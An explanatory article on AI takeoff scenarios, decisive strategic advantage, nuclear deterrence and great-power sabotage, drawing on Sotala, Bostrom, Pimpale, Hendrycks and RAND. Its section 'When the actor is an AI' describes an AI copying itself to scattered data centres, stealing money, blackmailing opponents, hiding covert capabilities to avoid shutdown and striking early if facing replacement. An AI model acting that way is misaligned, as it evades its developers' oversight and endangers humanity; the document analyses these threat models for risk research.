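# How AI Could Gain Power Rapidly: Speed Explosions, Intelligence Explosions, Hardware Overhang and Trading AIs

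## What an AI takeoff is and which routes have been proposed

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Its length and shape affect whether governments, rival firms and safety researchers would have time to respond, and whether a single AI project would end up far stronger than everyone else. Writers have proposed several mechanisms that could make the period short. Machines might design faster machines, or more intelligent ones. Existing computers might be enough to run a great many AIs as soon as the software is available. A community of AIs might trade mostly among themselves and outgrow the human economy.

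Most of these proposals start from artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) uses the term for AI that performs at or above human level across many domains, including ones new to it. A superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in practically every field.

### Speed, continuity and date of arrival

People in the field call forecasts of when AGI will arrive "timelines". The textbook of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, distinguishes these from takeoff speed, which concerns what happens once powerful AI exists. Someone may expect AGI in 2060 followed by a takeoff of a few weeks, or AGI next year followed by a takeoff of thirty years.

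Speed of takeoff also differs from speed of diffusion, the rate at which new abilities change the economy. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, point out that the two speeds could diverge. AI might improve very quickly inside a laboratory while output and employment barely changed, and outsiders would see little of the takeoff until the laboratory released something.

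Authors disagree on what counts as fast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary, measures clock time from AI at about human level to AI that vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, call a takeoff fast if it takes months or less and slow if it takes years or decades. They also accept a different endpoint, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. Sotala and Yampolskiy call a takeoff "hard" if an AGI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less, and "soft" if it is slow enough for people to keep interacting with the AI. A takeoff of 18 months is therefore moderate by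 Bostrom's scale, could be hard by Sotala and Yampolskiy's, and falls on the border between Cotton-Barratt and Ord's two ranges.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper that models limits on AI development, measures takeoff from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed this takes 18 months, a figure the paper takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the group's published forecasts for this period have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years, so even the forecast with the shortest tail leaves a one-in-ten chance that takeoff lasts more than three and a half years.

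Continuity is a separate property. A takeoff is continuous if AI roughly follows the path expected from past progress, and discontinuous if it jumps off that path. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of the competing usages, uses the researcher Katja Grace's measure of a jump, which is the number of years of earlier progress that would have brought the same gain. If test scores had been rising by 10 points a year and one new system added 50, the jump would be worth about five years.

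Continuous progress can still be very quick. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away. The post discusses a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Many people called this a "slow" takeoff because it had no jump. The post *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* objects to the label and tentatively argues that smooth takeoffs will be quicker in calendar time, because the AI available at each stage is already helping to produce more.

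A takeoff may also change pace partway through. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe one that seems soft for ten years, until a hardware breakthrough makes it hard. They also describe a mechanism that needs no breakthrough. If AI takes over part of the work of AI research and does it almost instantly, the part left to people limits the speed of the whole. Research runs at most twice as fast as before if people still do half of the original work, but could run about a hundred times as fast if they do only 1 percent. Steady automation would therefore look harmless for a long time and produce most of its acceleration near the end.

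### Compute, copying and growth

In AI, "compute" means computing resources, namely chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the model performs well on data or tasks. Training compute is the computation this takes. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses each time it does some work. A developer pays for training once per model, but inference costs rise with the amount of work the model does.

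Both draw on the same chips, so a laboratory has to divide them. *Agreements Have a Clock* distinguishes three uses: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* sets the shares at 45, 50 and 5 percent, respectively, for laboratories racing at full speed. These figures are a model's assumptions rather than company data, but they give an idea of the proportions forecasters have in mind.

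A trained model is a computer file that anyone who holds it can copy, and each copy has all the skills of the original. Sotala (2012) lists copyability among the advantages that digital minds might have over humans, along with better communication and the direct transfer of skills. A hospital that wants another surgeon must find someone with many years of training, whereas a firm that wants another instance of an AI needs only the chips to run it. The size of an AI workforce thus depends on inference compute. Authors often state this size in human equivalents, each being the amount of AI labour that does one person's work.

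We can describe how fast such a workforce or its abilities might grow by the doubling time, which is the time a quantity takes to become twice as large. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year, for example, doubles in about 23 years. Growth is exponential if the doubling time stays the same and faster than exponential if it keeps shrinking. In the following example, both quantities start at 1 and take a year to double for the first time. The quantity in the third column keeps doubling every year, while each doubling in the fourth column takes half as long as the one before.

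| Doublings | Level reached | Months needed, exponential | Months needed, faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 36 | 21 |
| 4 | 16 | 48 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 120 | just under 24 |

The intervals 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on add up to 24 months, so mathematically the accelerating quantity passes every finite level before the end of the second year. Any physical quantity would reach some limit first, and much of the debate about takeoff concerns how far away the limits are. Early data do little to distinguish the two kinds of growth, because both quantities equal 2 at the end of the first year.

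Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines takeoff speed by how quickly world output doubles. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast otherwise. An economy that doubled in eight years, then in four, two and one would count as a slow takeoff even though its growth was faster than exponential. Definitions of "slow" vary in this literature, so it helps to check which one a writer is using.

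### Where the list of routes comes from

Many later discussions use a classification from the survey by Kaj Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. They saw two ways for AGI to become powerful enough to threaten humanity. Society might hand over more and more work and decisions to it, or the AGI's power might rise suddenly. They divided the sudden cases into those that come from more hardware, better hardware or better software.

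Sotala's blog post *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) presented these three sudden routes and the gradual one as four separate ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage over humans. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (2017) added a collective takeoff, an idea from Magnus Vinding and J. Storrs Hall, who had argued that an AI would do better to trade with others than to improve itself alone. Sotala's book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019) brought these routes together and added one more, an AI that is dangerous because of a single "crucial capability". The full list follows.

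- In a hardware overhang, enough computing hardware already exists to run thousands or millions of AIs by the time someone writes the software for them.
- In a speed explosion, machines design faster machines, so that each round of design takes less time.
- In an intelligence explosion, an AI designs a more capable AI, which uses its greater ability to design one that is more capable still.
- In a collective takeoff, a community of AIs, none of them dominant alone, comes to deal mainly with its own members and outgrows human society.
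- In a gradual shift of power, firms and governments give one task after another to AI because it is cheaper or better, until AI systems run large parts of society.
- An AI with a crucial capability, for instance in biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, does enormous damage without being superhuman in other fields.

Sotala classifies the hardware overhang, the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as forms of individual takeoff, in which one AI system or project pulls ahead of the rest of the world, although an overhang could equally produce many AIs at once. Whether one project pulls ahead is a separate question from how fast the world changes. The economist Robin Hanson thinks AI could cut the economy's doubling time to months, but considers it unlikely that any one project, or even a small set of them, would outstrip everyone else.

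Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published in 2025, classifies the routes differently, by which inputs to AI development AI itself improves. Better software alone could drive a software intelligence explosion. If AI also improves chip technology, Forethought calls the result an AI-technology intelligence explosion, and if AI expands chip production as well, a full-stack intelligence explosion. Faster chips, which Sotala treats as a separate route, are one of several feedback loops in this scheme.

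The word "disjunctive" in Sotala's titles comes from logic, where a disjunction ("A or B or C") is true if any one of its parts is true. Sotala was answering critics who said that the case for AI risk rested on a chain of events (an AI escapes, grows powerful, stays undetected, and so on), each of which had to happen. Long chains are improbable. If each of five steps has an even chance, the chance of all five happening is about 3 percent. Sotala replied that there are several chains and that any one of them would suffice. If there were four independent routes, each with a 10 percent chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one did so would be 34 percent. Closing one off completely would only lower that to 27 percent, so safeguards have to deal with every route.

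The 34 percent figure assumes that the routes are independent, but they are not. Nearly all of them require AI of about human level, so if that proved out of reach, most would fail together. Each route also depends on a series of steps, some of them doubtful. Listing more routes answers the objection that AI risk depends on one elaborate story, but it doesn't show that any particular route is likely.

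### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, sets out his three forms of superintelligence that these routes might produce. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but so much faster that the outside world seems to it to move very slowly. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing group or system. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

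The three are good at different things. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would be only a little quicker than one. Collectives do best on work that divides into independent parts, and larger ones must spend more effort on communication. But their members may bring a variety of knowledge and approaches that a single mind lacks.

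Sotala and Yampolskiy later roughly matched Bostrom's forms to their own routes. A speed explosion would produce a speed superintelligence, and an intelligence explosion would produce a quality superintelligence. A hardware overhang could lead to any mixture of the three forms, because the hardware's owners could use the spare computing power to run more copies of an AI, faster copies or better ones. Once it had grown enough, a trading community of AIs would meet Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence.

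Bostrom expects that each form could eventually lead to the others, and Sotala makes the same point about the routes. Spare hardware could run many AIs working as engineers, which might design faster chips. AIs running on those chips would do more research each month, including research on how to build more capable AI, and more capable AI could improve the chips again. A route that stalled might therefore still set off another.

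## What a decisive strategic advantage is and what it would take

Several of these routes could make one AI project much more capable than its rivals, but that might not be enough for the project, or its AI, to rule the world. In 2014, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The other advantages might include factories, chips, soldiers or allies.

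A DSA is a capability that its holder may decline to use, whereas a singleton is a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. An actor with a DSA could set up a singleton by force, but states could also create one by agreeing to a world government, without any state first dominating the others.

Having the best AI is a much weaker condition than either. A company whose model leads every benchmark still needs chips, electricity and a government that lets it operate. States have similar dependencies. In RAND's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026), Matan Chorev, who directs its research on global and emerging risks, expects the United States and China to find it harder than they hoped to turn AI advantages into geopolitical dominance, because both will still depend on outsiders for resources, inputs and markets. He also expects emerging powers to fall further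 behind these two, since none of them has the combination of chips, compute, capital, talent and energy that frontier AI requires. If both expectations are right, the United States and China would be very strong, but neither would be dominant.

An AI could also cause a catastrophe without being able to take over the world. Sotala therefore added the concept of a major strategic advantage (MSA), a level of advantage sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. For example, Sotala describes an AI that could destroy humanity but would destroy itself too. This AI has no DSA because it could never rule the world, but people have just as much reason to fear it. Safeguards designed to detect only AIs capable of taking over would miss it.

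In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the policy researcher Govind Pimpale finds Bostrom's definition too broad for judging particular weapons. Under Pimpale's definition, an actor has a DSA if it could unilaterally stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while continuing its own development, and could plausibly have the political will to do so. This is stricter than Bostrom's definition because it requires will, which Bostrom deliberately kept separate, but looser because the actor need not govern anyone. Pimpale reasons that whoever can freeze all rivals' technology will eventually dominate the world.

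If the definition of a DSA includes the will to use a weapon, then whether a weapon confers a DSA depends on who holds it. Pimpale's example is a pathogen that would kill 99 percent of humanity and spare a few people who were immune. A terrorist group might accept that result, but no democracy would, so only the terrorists would gain a DSA from it. But an election or a coup can change political will without changing the weapons, so Bostrom's separation of capability from will seems safer for judging how dangerous a capability is.

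### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical parallel is the period after 1945 when only the United States had atomic weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but Pimpale extends the period of American advantage to the mid-1950s because the Soviets at first lacked practical weapons and ways to deliver them. Several hawks, including senior American officers, called for a preventive war before the advantage ended. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The idea never went beyond a planning exercise. Dwight Eisenhower, president from 1953, rejected such a war because it would kill so many people: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

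The United States had a major strategic advantage by any reasonable standard, but it did not create a singleton. It is debatable whether it had a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) in Bostrom's sense. No rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons, but complete domination would have required defeating the Soviet Union and then policing every country that might build a bomb. The United States did not have a DSA by Pimpale's definition, because its leaders were unwilling to use force to stop the Soviet nuclear programme.

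Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that during America's four-year nuclear monopoly, its leaders did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, did not want another war and did not want to look like the aggressor. The episode is good evidence that a state can hold an enormous military lead and let it lapse. But it is only one case, and the United States was a democracy that had just fought a world war. Stalin might have acted differently with the same lead.

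### From better AI to domination

An argument that superior AI would lead to world domination has to establish four premises:

1. The leader can turn AI research into usable weapons or other leverage.
2. It can do so before rivals copy the work or find a counter to it.
3. It can prevent retaliation, or live with the damage.
4. It is willing to act, or at least to make threats that others believe.

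Nuclear weapons are a hard test for all four. A state has a secure second strike if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. Even a far more advanced opponent would then suffer too much damage for conquest to be worthwhile. Winter-Levy gives two examples of how little economic superiority helps. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Neither advantage has let the stronger side force concessions on matters the weaker country considers vital.

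*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), uses submarines to show what faster research could do to such a balance. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond where it had been expected to be when that submarine retired.

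The tenfold figure is an assumption, and Pruet and colleagues found little systematic evidence on how much AI speeds up science. They cite Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25, but also critics who think AI could slow science down by letting researchers get good predictions from flawed theories. The evidence has since become stronger. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) lists a solution of the Riemann hypothesis and the design of novel viruses that kill bacteria among recent achievements of AI-assisted research, but notes that AI does best where a machine can check the answer.

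Weapons are harder to check than proofs, because somebody has to build and test them. Pimpale accepts in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that even infinitely capable AI would at some point have to wait for people to run experiments. Armed forces then have to adopt what the laboratories produce. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, believes that the military impact of AI depends mainly on this step, and that a force that cannot manage it cannot benefit from the technology available to it.

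Computing power may matter for the same reason. Pruet and colleagues leave open whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI computing capacity could make discoveries decisively faster. They suggest tracking how much useful AI output a country can sustain and how long its government would need to redirect that capacity in an emergency. A country with many chips scattered among private firms might be worse off in a crisis than one with fewer chips that its military could use at once.

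Discoveries also spread. Foreign Affairs predicts that most will come from private firms and academics using commercial models and will quickly reach America's rivals, so the United States would have only a short time to turn each breakthrough into a lasting capability. A weapon that takes longer to build therefore requires a larger initial lead.

### Whether a large lead could disarm a nuclear power

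Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that whether deterrence survives matters more than which country gets AGI first. Deterrence would keep the winner of the race from ruling the world, and its failure would endanger everyone, whoever wins.

Lalwani describes three ways to take away a rival's second strike. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal at once, disable the networks through which leaders order retaliation, or build defences good enough to stop the surviving missiles. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could make a combination of these possible. Pimpale thinks the obstacle so far has been cost, since physics does not rule out finding hidden forces, striking them together and intercepting what remains.

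The argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount one side must spend to neutralise each weapon the other side adds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side relying on missile defence will lose a spending race. Pimpale imagines that AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival, which has no such AI, still pays $1 million for each missile. The rival would then spend ten times as much to add a missile as the leader spends to stop it.

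This illustration requires the cost of interceptors to fall a hundredfold. In the same article, Pimpale forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, which would only make the two prices equal. The longer post on counterforce strikes gives a more optimistic forecast, in which unit costs fall by orders of magnitude.

Even a tenfold reduction in cost would be hard to achieve. Pimpale uses the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of the cost of aerospace hardware comes from intellectual work. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and sales and administration another 21 or 22 percent. If AI did all of this for free, the companies would still have to pay for production and launch operations, which make up the remaining 31 to 51 percent, so their total costs would fall by a factor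 of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting those remaining costs by between two thirds and four fifths. Pimpale replies that some of these costs are also intellectual work, and that research and testing account for much of the price of purchased components. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

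Pimpale thinks only the United States or China could attempt such a strike, and estimates that either would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. The plan depends heavily on missile defence, because some weapons would almost certainly survive the strike. The United States now has 44 interceptors, each about 55 percent likely to succeed, but Pimpale envisages around 100,000 in orbit.

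Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that an attacker could ever be confident enough of finding everything. One missile submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could ruin the attack. If an attacker had to find ten submarines and had an independent 95 percent chance of finding each, it would find all ten only about 60 percent of the time. Even with a 99 percent chance for each, it would miss at least one about one time in ten. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a new sensor that exposed one submarine might expose them all, and a countermeasure the attacker had failed to notice could hide them all.

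Many countermeasures are cheap. States can build decoys, hang netting over roads and make mobile launchers drive faster, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's. Retaliation may not depend on leaders surviving. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may contain instructions to retaliate if an attack destroys the country, and the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter to launch a response automatically if its leadership was gone.

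Pimpale accepts that defenders have options but expects an attacker with better AI to overcome each countermeasure faster than the defender can devise another. Winter-Levy also regards relative speed as critical, because a window of vulnerability opens whenever AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened states adapt. Something like this happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy became good at tracking the Soviet Union's noisy submarines. Winter-Levy believes the Navy never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. Pimpale thinks the United States came closer, citing a secret 1983 government study which found, under generous assumptions, that a new American missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

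Some preparations would be easier to hide than others. If AI suddenly made the United States much better at interpreting data that its satellites already collect, other countries might not notice. The plan depends most on a huge missile shield, which would be among the hardest parts to hide because it would take years to build. Winter-Levy expects rivals to see such projects and respond. Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise part of the work, at the risk that spies would discover it.

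A fast takeoff would make windows of vulnerability more likely, and Lalwani says it could change the whole assessment. Governments would still need time to test new systems, revise doctrine and build hardware. A lead of a few months looks far too short for a disarming strike, but the possibility is much harder to dismiss if the lead is several years and the leader has an industrial base to match.

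AI could also make nuclear war more likely without giving anyone a DSA. Goldstein and Salib expect states that feared for their arsenals to take extreme measures, such as giving more officers authority to launch or building automatic systems like Perimeter. A weak state might threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, large enough to cause a nuclear winter. Missile defences couldn't stop this, because the state wouldn't need to launch any missiles. These measures would all raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch or detonation.

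### Willingness and political control

An attacker might decide to accept some retaliation. Nuclear specialists disagree about how much difference a partly successful first strike would make. According to the theory of mutual assured destruction, which most academics in the field favour, destroying 90 percent of an arsenal achieves little because the rest can still devastate the attacker. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been US policy, see an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. If they are right, AI could make a first strike more tempting, or a threat to escalate more believable, even if some of the enemy's weapons would survive.

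Leaders would have to decide whether to attack without being able to test the strike first. Lalwani asks whether an American president would trust an AI system's report of the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon enough to attack. Pimpale points out that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo against nuclear use. However, smaller warheads would not make the attacker any surer that the strike would work.

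A state may not have to attack. Pimpale calls a capability public if its owner can reveal it and still use it, as with today's nuclear arsenals. A rival that expected to lose any war against a state with such a capability might give in without fighting. The state would first have to convince the rival that it would lose, however, and a threat based on an untested disarming strike might not do that.

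Even an unbeatable military cannot always get the political results it wants. Winter-Levy gives the examples of Vietnam and the Taliban, which both defeated the United States with vastly inferior technology. To dominate the world, the leader would have to solve this problem in every country at once, which would take tools of surveillance and administration as well as weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might also supply these tools, and warn that AI-driven surveillance could support an unshakable totalitarian regime.

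They also distinguish two levels of military superiority. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overturn the nuclear balance and leave its rivals at its mercy. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue adversaries while their nuclear deterrents remained intact, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. Only a strategic monopoly would be a DSA in Bostrom's sense.

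Dominance in conflicts below the nuclear level would still change a great deal. Nuclear powers do not normally threaten nuclear war over conflicts outside their own territory, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed. Goldstein and Salib infer that a country with a monopoly on AGI could win almost any proxy war it chose to fight, and might start more of them. If China were that country, the United States probably could not stop it from expanding in the South China Sea, but could still deter an invasion of American soil.

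### Sabotage by rivals

A state that feared a rival's DSA could act before the rival gained it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states would disable any AI project that came close to giving its owner dominance, because the AI would threaten everyone's survival if the owner lost control of it and rivals' survival if the owner kept control. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

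The methods would range from espionage and covert tampering to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme, missile strikes on data centres, although Hendrycks and colleagues think such strikes would probably be unnecessary. A large project would be hard to defend. Underground data centres can take three to five times as long to build as ordinary ones, would push the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that MAIM already describes relations between the AI superpowers and may postpone superintelligence.

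However, Pimpale thinks sabotage would be useless once the lead was large, because the leader would already have trained sufficiently capable AIs. Pimpale also expects physical attacks on data centres or researchers to start wars. The rival has to know what is happening too, and Sarma and colleagues noted that AI could improve very quickly inside a laboratory while outsiders saw little of it.

The pace of progress also affects the incentive to attack. Pruet and colleagues consider two countries, one leading in AI and the other permanently behind. If the benefits of AI grow gradually with the resources invested, the weaker country loses by attacking and can wait without suffering unacceptable harm. If capabilities jump and quickly bring a decisive advantage, attacking first becomes more attractive. A rival is therefore most tempted to sabotage the leader in a fast takeoff, when it also has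 the least time to notice the danger and act.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the geopolitical race towards AGI as a series of games. Root extends the model to cumulative risks, such as misuse, proliferation or AI with the wrong goals, and says these could create conditions for rivals to cooperate on nonproliferation.

Some critics object to the kind of world MAIM would produce. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr credits the proposal with starting a necessary debate but does not want great powers to enforce limits on AI by threatening to attack each other. He would rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry more about the belief that the first country to reach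 AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, because that belief drives the race. They would make AI infrastructure more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less. In RAND's podcast about the paper, *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger adds that countries acting on guesses about the future become unpredictable and easily misunderstand one another.

Nuclear deterrence complicates the case for MAIM. A country whose nuclear arsenal would survive a rival's superintelligence has less need to stop the rival from building it, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would risk nuclear retaliation. A state has the strongest motive for sabotage if it expects its deterrent to fail, even if that expectation is mistaken.

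### RAND's strategy for an unsettled question

RAND published a US strategy for superintelligence in September 2026 that leaves open whether anyone can gain a DSA. Chessen (2026), in *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, presents seven archetypal strategies, all of which rely on unresolved assumptions. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, summarises them:

- Dominance: the United States leads the development of AI and suppresses other programmes.
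- Co-development: an American-led consortium that includes China builds safe superintelligence with shared governance and computing power.
- Preparedness: countries coordinate informally, and the United States builds up its ability to absorb AI incidents and recover from them.
- Moratorium: all countries stop AI development above agreed thresholds, with verification.
- Deterrence: the United States halts its own most advanced work and prevents foreign programmes from continuing, if necessary by destroying them.
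- Continuity of society: if all else fails, hardened and self-sufficient settlements preserve some human populations.
- Acceleration: the United States relies on markets, competition and rapid iteration to make AI safe.

The choice of strategy depends on five uncertainties. One is whether a single actor can build a decisive lead. If so, and the United States expects to keep that lead, a unilateral strategy may be sensible. If proliferation or something else makes a decisive strategic advantage impossible, nobody can use AI to dictate terms to the world. The other four uncertainties are how soon AI will become too dangerous, whether humans and AI can coexist, whether countries can agree on restraint, and whether technology controls can hold back other programmes.

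Chessen argues that committing to one strategy too early or too late would close off the rest. RAND therefore recommends investing now in AI safety, monitoring of AI systems at home and abroad, reformed security institutions and emergency plans. Clark agrees that preserving these options will cost a lot, and thinks current US policy mostly resembles acceleration. However, rivals may be unable to tell whether a country has already chosen dominance or is only keeping that option open, and they would have a motive for sabotage in either case.

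### When the actor is an AI

If a state seeks dominance through AI, the AI itself could gain that dominance instead. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments in a close race would accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI if they thought losing to a rival would be worse. By comparison, when Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

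An AI acting on its own behalf would start out weaker than a government because it would have no factories, soldiers or legal authority. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that copies itself to scattered data centres, steals money as North Korea has done, blackmails its opponents and hacks robots to act in the physical world. They also describe a slower route, in which companies and armed forces hand one decision after another to AI because those that refuse fall behind. In that case, people would give the AI control of their existing weapons, so it would not need to build its own.

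One rival that might adapt in time is the AI's own developer, which could at first switch it off. The AI would therefore have to rely on covert capabilities, Pimpale's term for those that lose their value once others know about them. A government can win concessions by revealing a weapon, but an AI that revealed one too soon would risk being shut down. It would therefore have less reason to bargain and more reason to strike without warning.

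The threat of nuclear retaliation might not deter an AI the way it deters governments. Nuclear deterrence threatens what governments value, above all their cities and people, and Pimpale observes that it may not work on terrorists or dictators who care about neither. An AI with copies in many places might be equally indifferent. But it would need chips and electricity, and people to maintain both until machines could do so. A nuclear war would destroy much of what it needed. As long as it needed people, the AI would resemble Sotala's example of one that cannot destroy humanity without destroying itself, and would have at most an MSA. It would come closer to a DSA as robots and automated factories took over the work of keeping it running.

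Winter-Levy finds that human concerns, such as fear of public opinion and of another war, restrained Washington in the 1940s. An AI has no voters, and whether it would have scruples depends on the goals its training produced. It would still face uncertainty, because it couldn't rehearse a takeover, just as a government can't rehearse a disarming strike, and its developers might delete it if it failed. An AI that expected to grow stronger would have reason to wait, but one that expected its developers to replace it soon might act with a much lower chance of success.

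## Speed explosions and the time each round takes

An actor could gain a lead over its rivals by thinking faster than they do. In a speed explosion, AIs design faster machines and then run on them, so each round of design takes less time than the last. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes this from an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one.

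### A faster mind and a better mind

Chalmers assumes that a system does not become more intelligent just by running faster. A chess beginner who could suddenly think a hundred times faster would examine many more moves before her clock ran out, and would win more games. But she would still miss any kind of sacrifice that she would never notice however long she looked, because running the same mind faster only brings forward the answers it would have reached anyway.

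Either explosion could therefore happen without the other. Chips might get faster while AI stayed at human level, or AI might become more intelligent while chip speed stayed the same. Chalmers thinks the two would work particularly well together. A machine might need two years of its own thinking time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. If each successor could do the same indefinitely, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within four calendar years.

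Thinking faster also differs from having more thinkers. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, distinguishes work that many processors can share from work in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes one processor 1,023 steps, but 512 processors can do it in ten by adding pairs, then pairs of the results, and so on. Calculating how three stars will move under each other's gravity can't be divided up like this, because each position depends on the previous one. A million extra AIs would barely shorten a chain of reasoning like this, but an AI that thought twice as fast would finish it in half the time.

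In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter replied to Chalmers by comparing how such a process would look from inside and from outside. Suppose a society of AIs lives in a simulated world, and faster computers speed up the AIs and their surroundings equally. Life inside goes on as before, because the inhabitants' clocks have sped up along with their thoughts, but the world outside seems to slow down. Outside observers see the society race ahead until they can no longer follow it. Speed is relative, and Sandberg likewise notes that nothing would change if everything sped up equally.

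### Solomonoff's model and the four-year series

The argument for a speed explosion starts from Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles at regular intervals. Chalmers quotes a version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published in 1996. Suppose chip designers take two years to double computing speed, and human-level AIs take over all their work. After two years the AIs run twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. These times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ...) add up to four years, at which point speed in the model becomes infinite.

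For the AIs, every round still takes two years. They would experience 20 years of work in the first ten rounds, while people outside would see all ten finish about a day and a half before the four years are up.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, presents the same series as a toy version of an argument by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. The original equations are somewhat different. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, followed two quantities: *c*, the size of the computer science community, counting AIs as members, and *x*, the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1, when the AIs are about to add to the human community. They change according to two rules:

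- d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*. The community grows at a rate equal to spending on AI, *R*, times what each dollar buys.
- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*. Computing power per dollar grows by a percentage that is proportional to the size of the community.

Solomonoff chose *A* so that a community of constant size would double computing power per dollar every four years, which was his estimate of the trend in 1985. If AIs doubled the size of the community, the doubling time would fall to two years. As computing got cheaper, each dollar would buy more AI researchers, who would make computing cheaper still.

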